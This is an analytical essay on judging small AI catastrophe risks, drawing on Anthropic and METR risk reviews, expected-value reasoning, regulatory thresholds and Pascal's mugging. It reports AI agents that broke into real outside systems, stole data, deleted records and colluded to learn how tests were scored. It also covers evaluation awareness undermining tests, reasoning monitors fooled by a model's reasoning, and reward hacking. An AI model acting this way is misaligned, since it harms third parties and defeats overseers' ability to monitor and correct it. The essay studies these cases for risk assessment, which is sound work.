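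METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an unredacted version of the case. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting arguments weak. It thought Opus 4.6 differed too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's behaviour to be strongly reassuring, and asked for experiments showing that changes of this size don't affect a model's goals. It was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was unable to hide such goals. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of what the model could do by itself was a small survey of Anthropic's own staff.

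METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations." The strength of this evidence depends on how soon a dangerous model would cause a visible incident. Suppose someone gives a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, and thinks a dangerous model would have a 20% chance of causing a visible incident in that time. Seeing no incident should lower the 2% only to 1.6%. The drop would be larger if a dangerous model were likely to misbehave openly, and there would be no drop if it were certain to wait longer than those few weeks.

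By April, Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave less weight to the record of earlier models because the jump in capability was larger than before, and rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models." Anthropic was following the conditions it had set in February. Someone who only counted months without a disaster would have become more confident over the same period.

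### The failures of 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

Seven hundred of the 1,200 agents failed, and their failures were not independent. If each agent had had a one in 100,000 chance of attacking, independent of the others, the chance of two or more attacking would have been about one in 14,000. An evaluator who tested the agents one at a time could have measured each agent's risk accurately and still not have foreseen what they would do together.

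OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and on July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The people running the tests had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes the outcomes:

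- Claude Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems and got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs, took user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real.

The third outcome was partly luck. When researchers restarted that model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack. The run looks safer than it was if judged only by how it ended, as did the shuttle flights that returned with eroded seals.

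On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

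Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that it had wrongly left out of the scan. One showed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January 2026. When METR drew some comfort from that model's quiet weeks in public use, nobody had noticed this serious earlier incident. METR's statement was still accurate, because it concerned public use and the incident happened in a test before release.

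### Searching 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from training, testing and other internal work. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The incidents look extremely rare or fairly common depending on which runs we compare them with.

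| Runs examined | Runs that harmed or broke into outside systems | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 481 million transcripts in the wide search | 7 | One in 69 million |
| About 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in the first scan | 6 | One in 23,500 |
| 43 runs of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute | 9 | One in five |

The first rate is low mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity or reason to attack anything, so we can learn little from them about what it would do if it had both. The last rate comes from a very capable model doing a hacking task with its usual safeguards off and a real internet connection. Few users run a model that way, but the sabotage that worries Anthropic would also involve a capable model with unusual access, so the last rate is more relevant to that risk.

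The wide search found all four known incidents and no others. That is a good sign, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have found all four about 6% of the time. The search also looked for signs of internet access, so it could not have found a model that quietly spoiled a piece of safety research without going online.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, similarly objected to Anthropic's claim that monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. He asked, "are you sure you would notice?", because the company had not noticed the attacks until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) largely concedes the point about tests. The company had been monitoring its internal coding agents, but for most tests it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and the largest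 gap in monitoring was in tests run by outside partners.

### From "very low" to "low"

In mid-August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." The company cited the recent incidents. But it added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'," according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

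The security blog rud.is (2026) called this a precautionary increase that Anthropic did not think its formal reasoning required. The increase can also follow from ordinary probability because, as Ord and colleagues showed, the overall risk depends on how likely an argument is to be sound as well as on what it implies. Suppose Anthropic's arguments imply a 0.1% risk, and the risk would be 2% if they were flawed. Someone who is 95% confident in the arguments should put the risk at about 0.2%. If the incidents reduce that confidence to 80%, the estimate should rise to about 0.5%, although the arguments still imply 0.1%. Thezvi, who disagreed with several of Anthropic's claims, said that this kind of uncertainty would justify "low" even for someone who broadly accepted all of them.

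There was also good reason to be less confident. The case for a low risk assumed that warning signs would be visible, but Anthropic had found three incidents only by searching old transcripts. It later acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. However, the February argument was about a different danger. The Claude models behaved recklessly in pursuit of an assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond it, worked with other agents or tried to conceal evidence. The incidents should therefore raise the estimated risk from reckless models considerably, and the risk from models with secret long-term goals much less.

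So the change was in the right direction, and mostly for the right reasons. Readers cannot check whether it was the right size, because Anthropic attaches no numbers to "very low" and "low." METR had made a related criticism in its review of the Opus 4.6 case, that Anthropic had never said even roughly how much misbehaviour would count against its conclusion. If Anthropic had done so, readers could have compared the summer's incidents with a standard set in advance.

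The evidence Anthropic gathered after August was mixed. The wide search found no further incidents of similar severity, but the company withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5 had ignored considerable evidence that the systems were real. When researchers made that evidence clearer, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm but attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

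### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in use, as people often do when they know someone is watching, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. This was METR's main reason for doubting Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was being tested, but thought this affected its behaviour only moderately and was not hiding anything important.

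The problem has since become harder to dismiss. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test. If it suspects one 96% of the time, only 400 of 10,000 clean tests are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.75%. Some of those 400 may not be informative either, because models don't always write down what affects their decisions, including a suspicion that they are being tested. A well-intentioned model would behave the same way whether or not it suspected a test, so this awareness makes tests least reliable for the models that testers most need to catch.

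The 96% figure doesn't mean that the model was convinced in each case, or that the suspicion changed its behaviour. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In the incidents Anthropic studied most closely, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. When Anthropic recreated that situation in an actual simulation, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Some of them might have held back if they had thought the harm was real, so the test may overstate how dangerous they are. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and we can't correct for it by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is always higher than the test results suggest.

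Monitoring has a related weakness. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact and found that these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

### The evidence for reassurance

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and no AI system has come close to killing millions of people. If ordinary conversations with current models often led to severe harm, the harm would be very hard to miss. The record includes far fewer cases of models working unsupervised with access to important systems.

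The worst Claude incidents all happened in cybersecurity tests where the testers had asked the model to carry out an attack and had turned off the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It later found that the safeguards on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents. Opus 4.7 also became much less likely to continue its attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. However, this kind of misbehaviour isn't confined to hacking tests. Xun and colleagues cite reports of AI agents that tried to hack government websites during ordinary data retrieval tasks.

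Newer models also do better on some of the relevant tests. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic's released models have also generally become less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence. Thirty per cent is still a high rate for severely harmful actions, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour. But the decline is evidence against the view that misbehaviour grows steadily with capability.

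There is some evidence about why the rates fell. Models sometimes earn rewards in training by cheating instead of completing the task, which developers call *reward hacking*. Anthropic suspected that this made models more willing to do harm in pursuit of a goal, so it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. None of the released models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. In April, the company had stopped changing its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for cheating or other faults. It returned those exercises to use only after fixing them.

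Airlines and regulators did something similar with engine shutdowns. Reward hacking is common enough to be counted, it is demonstrably connected to more serious misbehaviour, and developers can remove some of its causes. But the process is far less mature. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed exercises as false alarms, and by the spring it was producing new exercises faster than it could check them.

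Dangerous long-term goals also seem hard to create by accident, which is a further reason for reassurance. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the models tended to do so inconsistently or to admit it when asked. In one case, the researchers needed intensive extra training to stop a model from readily confessing its hidden objective. But the models were much weaker than Mythos Preview, and by April Anthropic said this significantly limited how far the findings applied.

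Outside reviewers have become somewhat more positive as they have gained access. Anthropic separately assesses the danger that AI could speed up research so much that people lose control of the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for this danger. For the August report, METR examined extensive private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was less thorough and relied only on Anthropic's written report. Anthropic had the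 right to veto its publication but removed nothing.

These assessments cover particular models at a particular time, and they were reassuring partly because the models' capabilities were still limited. Those limits are becoming harder to verify. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of its strongest internal model, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities."

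## Deciding how small a risk can be ignored

Someone may make all these allowances and still think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Whether people can then ignore it, as the second step of the rare-failure argument claims, also depends on the stakes and the cost of protection, so no single probability cut-off suits every risk.

### The expected-value rule

Written as a formula, the expected-value rule is that a measure is worth taking if

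reduction in probability × loss > cost.

To compare deaths with costs, economists must put a price on reducing the risk of death. US government agencies use about $10 million per life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that agencies get such figures by asking people what they would pay for a slightly lower risk, or by looking at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their own risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

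Now consider a catastrophe that would kill all 330 million people in the United States. Lowering its probability by one in a million is worth

0.000001 × 330,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 billion,

or $10 per person. This leaves out everyone in other countries and everyone not yet born. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, multiplying a probability by a loss does not tell anyone what value to put on humanity's future.

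A measure seldom removes a whole risk, so the reduction is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the share of it that the measure removes. The answer depends on both:

| Chance of catastrophe | Share removed | Most the measure is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | $330 billion |
| 0.12% (the median sceptic) | 1% | $40 billion |
| 0.12% (the median sceptic) | 0.01% | $400 million |
| One in a million | 1% | $33 million |
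| One in a billion | 1% | $33,000 |

A $3 billion programme passes the test in the first two rows and fails in the other three. If the same work could be done for $300 million, it would pass in the third row too. The two middle rows show that people who agree on the probability can still disagree about the programme because they disagree about whether it would work. If the probability is one in a billion, removing the entire risk would be worth only $3.3 million, so anyone who could justify that probability could ignore the risk for most purposes.

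A risk can also be worth studying even when it isn't worth an expensive remedy. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some danger is real and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance that it kills everyone in the country. The overall risk is then one in 100,000. A remedy that halves this risk costs $100 billion but is worth only $16.5 billion, so the government should not buy it.

But suppose a $100 million study could establish whether the danger is real. There is a 1% chance that it is, in which case the remedy would be worth $1.65 trillion, or $1.55 trillion more than it costs. The study's expected benefit is therefore 1% of $1.55 trillion, or $15.5 billion, which is 155 times its cost. This holds only if the study can settle the question while there is still time to act.

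### "Big bang, low bar"

Price, who compared the warnings about AI with those before the Challenger launch, sums up a related principle as "big bang, low bar": the worse a potential disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He wants the slogan to be as familiar as "correlation is not causation."

Price compares the risk with that of commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. He doesn't say what should correspond to a flight, and the answer greatly changes the result. If it is one conversation with a chatbot, and 800 million people have one each week, 80 catastrophes a week would be acceptable. If it is one year, the expected toll is 800 deaths a year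 worldwide, which is not far from the toll of three airliner crashes. On that reading, the median sceptic's estimate of one in 64,000 a year is too high to ignore, at more than 150 times the upper bound.

Price also argues that anyone who wants to set the worry aside needs an exceptionally strong case, because overlooking a real threat to humanity would be far worse than worrying about a false one. Emergency rooms and criminal courts also guard against the worse mistake. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones.

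This is convincing as a claim about which risks deserve attention. A doctor should examine everyone who arrives with chest pain, because an examination takes little effort, but it doesn't follow that the doctor should operate on all of them. Price's other example, the criminal court, supports the opposite conclusion, because there the burden of proof falls on the side that wants to act. Price himself recommends only that people take the risk seriously and study it alongside AI's present harms. He doesn't defend any particular restriction.

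Restrictions can also do harm. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation of technology might deprive people of cures for diseases. Suppose a one-year pause in AI development would delay medical advances that save 50,000 American lives a year. For the pause to save more lives than are lost to the delay, it would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all Americans by at least one in 6,600. Someone who thinks it would lower the chance by one percentage point should support it. The median sceptic, who puts the risk at 0.12%, should support it only if it would remove at least an eighth of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million should oppose the pause even if it would remove the risk entirely.

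Price recognises that his principle might seem to forbid almost anything if the imagined disaster is big enough, an objection known as Pascal's mugging. He replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

### Where regulators draw the line

Aviation regulators already apply something like Price's principle by requiring failures to be 100 times rarer with each step up in severity. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a "major" failure, which might injure passengers, should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a few people, and once in a billion hours for a catastrophic one.

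Engineers can't normally satisfy the FAA with a low estimated probability of failure alone. They must also justify the assumptions and data behind the estimate and show that no single failure would cause a catastrophe. These requirements guard against the problem Ord and colleagues described, in which the calculation itself is wrong.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that British nuclear regulators treat a risk above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means weighing the benefit of each further precaution against its cost.

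The limits for chemicals look similar but usually cover a lifetime. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cleans up a contaminated site, it generally aims to reduce the added lifetime risk of cancer to between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

Lawyers use the term *de minimis* for a risk too small to regulate, after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a strict workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, because the government had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. According to the lead opinion, a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well be concerned about a one in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour.

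Legislators can also forbid such exceptions. In 1987 an appeals court stopped the Food and Drug Administration from approving a dye with an estimated cancer risk of one in 19 billion, because Congress had banned colourings that cause cancer in animals, however small the risk.

AI has no equivalent number. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) reported that no AI developer had explicitly set the level of risk it would tolerate, and Levy and Perl argue that this should be a public decision rather than one for engineers or companies. Ziosi and colleagues say the leading companies rely instead on *capability thresholds*. If a model reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company adds safeguards or stops the release. Testing a model's abilities is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But these tests don't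 show how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place, so nobody can compare that risk with the limits for an airliner or a reactor.

### Many small risks and one shared risk

Borrowing the one-in-a-million limit for AI without asking what it was for would be a mistake. If a chemical gives each of 330 million people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, about 330 people will die, and the total will very probably be between 290 and 370. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance of an event that kills all 330 million together, each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same, but either everyone dies or, almost certainly, no one does.

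If the chemical turns out to be ten times as dangerous as regulators thought, they can discover this from the extra deaths and tighten the limit. They can't correct a limit for the shared risk this way, because all the deaths would come at once. The chemical also leaves nearly everyone alive to care for the sick, compensate families and continue what the dead had been doing.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) recounts how Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, distinguished the risk to an individual from the risk to society. A limit on individual risk makes sense for a chemical if society can absorb the deaths it causes, but for a risk shared by everyone, the same limit leaves out the loss of society itself.

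The simple expected-value rule also leaves this out. If we count only lives, at $10 million each, removing either risk is worth $3.3 billion. To justify a stricter limit for the shared risk, we have to count a further loss, such as the end of a country's institutions or of all its future generations, or argue that people should pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes. Both positions are reasonable, but they are value judgements that no safety record can settle.

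Shared risks also add up across their sources. If 100 developers each impose a one-in-a-million annual risk on everyone, the total is about one in 10,000 a year, even though each developer could call its own contribution negligible.

### What economists think is worth spending

The economist Charles Jones (2025) begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

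Jones then built a model of how much to spend on reducing the risk, counting only people already alive. In the baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In this case, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

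Optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to zero if it is 0.1%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was low or spending reduced it too little. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

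The model's percentages look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. Lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model seems to use ten years of spending to calculate the reduction in risk, but only one year to calculate the cost.

Under the expected-value rule, spending 1% of GDP for ten years, or about $8,500 per person, is worthwhile if it removes at least a twelfth of a 1% risk. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would remove only about a thirtieth. His broader point that a 1% risk could justify very large sums still holds if safety work is a few times more effective than he assumes there, but nobody has good evidence on how effective it is.

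*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects instead that such estimates assume a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without examining whether it would have any incentive to. In an earlier model, Jones also considered what people would lose by giving up AI, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI made people live longer. *The AI Dilemma*, a commentary on that model, shows that the case for accepting a high risk is weaker if the economy would grow without advanced AI.

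Shulman and Thornley took a more conventional approach. They assumed that a $400 billion, ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Five billion people are at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Using a low value of $7 million per life, and discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, they valued the lives saved at $646 billion. Under assumptions they find more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

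The estimate that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points is the weak point, because it is their own judgement. If the true figure were below about 0.06, the programme would fail the test on their cautious assumptions. They put the total risk from the three sources at about 1.85% per decade, so the programme needs to remove only about a thirtieth of it to pass. But if the total were 20 times smaller, the programme would have to remove about two-thirds of it.

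Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by one in 65,000. The median sceptic's estimate is about one in 6,400 per decade, so cutting that risk by a tenth would be enough. Even a sceptic can therefore have good reason to support spending a few billion dollars on research, though not anything like 8% of GDP.

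### Counting future generations

Shulman and Thornley deliberately gave no weight to future generations. They argue that if it would be an overwhelming loss for those generations never to exist, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the loss makes such reductions so valuable in the first place. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a model in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity has the same chance, *r*, of going extinct in each century. The expected value of the future is then

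*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity is unlikely to last much longer than that. If *r* is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly 1,000 centuries.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*, and surviving is worth *v*/*r* (this century plus the expected future after it). The gain is their product, *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%, and removing it completely is worth only one century. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a tenth as much at 20% risk as at 2%. So a belief that extinction is very likely weakens the case that preventing it is enormously valuable.

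A century of human life is still worth a great deal, and the result doesn't affect calculations that count only people alive today. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) found a related effect, in which a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so reduces their incentive to invest in preventing it.

The main way to avoid Thorstad's result is to argue that the present is an unusually dangerous period. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the risk stays at 20% for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad finds little reason to expect such a sharp fall, since future technology may be more dangerous than today's. But he doesn't examine the suggestion that advanced AI would bring the other risks under control, an important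 omission when applying his argument to AI.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes three criticisms of earlier calculations:

- **They treat a large change as a small one.** Nick Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, because people could live on Earth for another billion years. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century.
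- **They ignore other dangers.** People saved from an engineered disease might die in a nuclear war instead. One study estimated that preventing biological catastrophes would cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculated this with a total risk of 20% per century and got $50 to $200. When he assumed that the spending would help only in the present century, he got $250 to $1,000.
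- **They assume a huge population.** Bostrom's billion years would contain 10 million billion lives. Birth rates are falling, and one projection that Thorstad cites has only 20 to 30 billion people still to be born.

These are disputes about facts more than mistakes in mathematics, and someone unsure of the facts should average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in the first case and 160 centuries in the second, so the weighted average is 1.7 centuries. About 94% of that value comes from the second case, despite its 1% probability.

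## Testing the Pascal's mugging objection

An outcome with a 1% chance can account for nearly all of the expected value in a calculation, as in the example about future centuries. An outcome with a one in a trillion chance can do the same if the stakes are large enough. Critics call this problem Pascal's mugging, and some of them think people who worry about AI are making this mistake.

### Why Pascal hands over his wallet

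The name comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician who argued that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven was reason enough to believe in God. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, showed that the problem also arises with finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and the stranger's number is vastly larger.

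Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that gives simpler hypotheses a higher prior. In the usual formal version, a hypothesis's prior probability halves with each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. If one more arrow takes ten more bits, going from 3↑↑3 victims to 3↑↑↑3 makes the threat about 1,000 times less likely but multiplies the number of victims by a figure too long to write out. Threats like this one would override all the AI's other goals. Yudkowsky was sure that something had gone wrong but had no solution.

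Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer with easier numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. He promises to bring back double the money tomorrow, then ten times, then 2,000 times. Pascal refuses, partly because larger promises are harder to believe. The mugger then claims to be a magician who can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he has this power and would keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days, so the expected gain is

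10^18/10^16 − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal hands over his wallet because he maximises expected value and his utility is *unbounded*, meaning that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. If he gives every promise a probability of at least *p*, the mugger can persuade him by promising more than 1/*p* happy days.

### Capping the value of an outcome

Pascal could deny that value grows without limit. If no outcome can be worth more than a trillion happy days, then at his odds the best possible offer is worth one ten-thousandth of a day. But the cap has to be low enough, because with any cap above 10 quadrillion days, Pascal would still pay. Kosonen points out in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that a very high cap still allows verdicts that seem fanatical.

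In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that a cap on value has strange consequences. The closer the universe is to the cap, the less any improvement can add. The value of helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could then depend on how many good things happened long ago in remote galaxies. A cap on badness is even harder to accept, because another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad when there has already been a lot of it.

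A cap on how bad an outcome can count would not justify ignoring AI risk either, unless the cap were so low that eight billion deaths counted as little worse than a few million.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another option is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, the naturalist Buffon made a similar proposal in 1777, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* quotes Monton's main reason, that people live only once. Consider a bet that has a one in 1,000 chance of winning $1 million and otherwise loses $10. On average it pays one cent more than a certain $990. Someone who could take the bet millions of times should prefer it to the certain $990, but someone who can take it only once will almost certainly lose $10.

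Ignoring probabilities below a threshold can fail because people can divide a large risk into parts that each fall below it. Rethink Priorities describes an example from the philosopher Richard Chappell, in which an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth. A billion people could each fire a missile at moderate cost, and each missile has an independent one in a billion chance of diverting the asteroid. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody fires, even though firing all the missiles would have about a 63% chance of diverting the asteroid.

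The same problem arises when one person repeatedly takes a small risk. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis roughly estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries an eight in a million chance of serious injury. A pedestrian who ignored any risk below one in 100,000 would never look, and crossing one road a day for 80 years would give them about a 20% chance of serious injury.

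A refined version, *tail discounting*, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extremes. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says this solves the problem of how finely to divide the outcomes. But someone who follows the rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. The asteroid problem also remains, because each person deciding alone would still ignore a one in a billion chance.

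### Believing large promises less

Pascal may have been wrong to give every promise the same probability, however large the promise. Perhaps the probability should fall at least as fast as the promise grows. The economist Robin Hanson proposed what Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a *leverage penalty*, which gives a claim a lower prior probability the more people's fates would depend on one person if it were true. If a threat to *N* people gets a probability of no more than 1/*N*, the expected number of deaths never exceeds one. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might also rule out claims that are probable enough to act on.

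Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue to show another weakness. Their Pascal says that the chance of receiving *x* promised days is

1/(1,000,000 × (*x* + 1,000)).

Multiplying this by *x* always gives less than a millionth of a day, so no promise is worth a wallet. The mugger then announces that 2^*x* colleagues are silently making the same promise, which multiplies the expected value by 2^*x*, so it again grows without limit. Pascal can put 2^*x* into his formula, but the mugger can invent something even larger. Pascal admits that he chose the new formula only because it lets him keep his wallet.

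### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan's own solution is that Pascal has considered only half of the possibilities. Another magician might reward him with 1,000 quadrillion happy days for *refusing*. That is absurd, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's story, so the two possibilities cancel out and he keeps his wallet.

The offer may even make the mugger's story less likely, since someone with unlimited powers would hardly need 10 livres. But that alone would not protect Pascal from the argument, because if it made the story 1,000 times less likely, the mugger could compensate by promising 1,000 times as much.

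This reply resembles Ord and colleagues' answer about the falling pencil, and its advantage is that Pascal can still take small probabilities seriously elsewhere. If he fears that the mugger will hit him, he should step back, because he has ordinary evidence that distance makes a blow less likely and no comparable evidence to offset it.

The weakness of this argument is that the two possibilities must cancel almost exactly. At Pascal's odds the offer is worth 100 happy days, so if paying is even 2% more likely to bring the reward than refusing, he gains two days in expectation for a wallet worth only one. People keep their promises more often than chance, which might be enough to make paying worthwhile. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal, from his position, has no reason to favour either possibility.

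### Paying up

The remaining response is to accept that Pascal should pay. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson concludes that funding the research can be the better choice even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

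He admits this seems wrong, but thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

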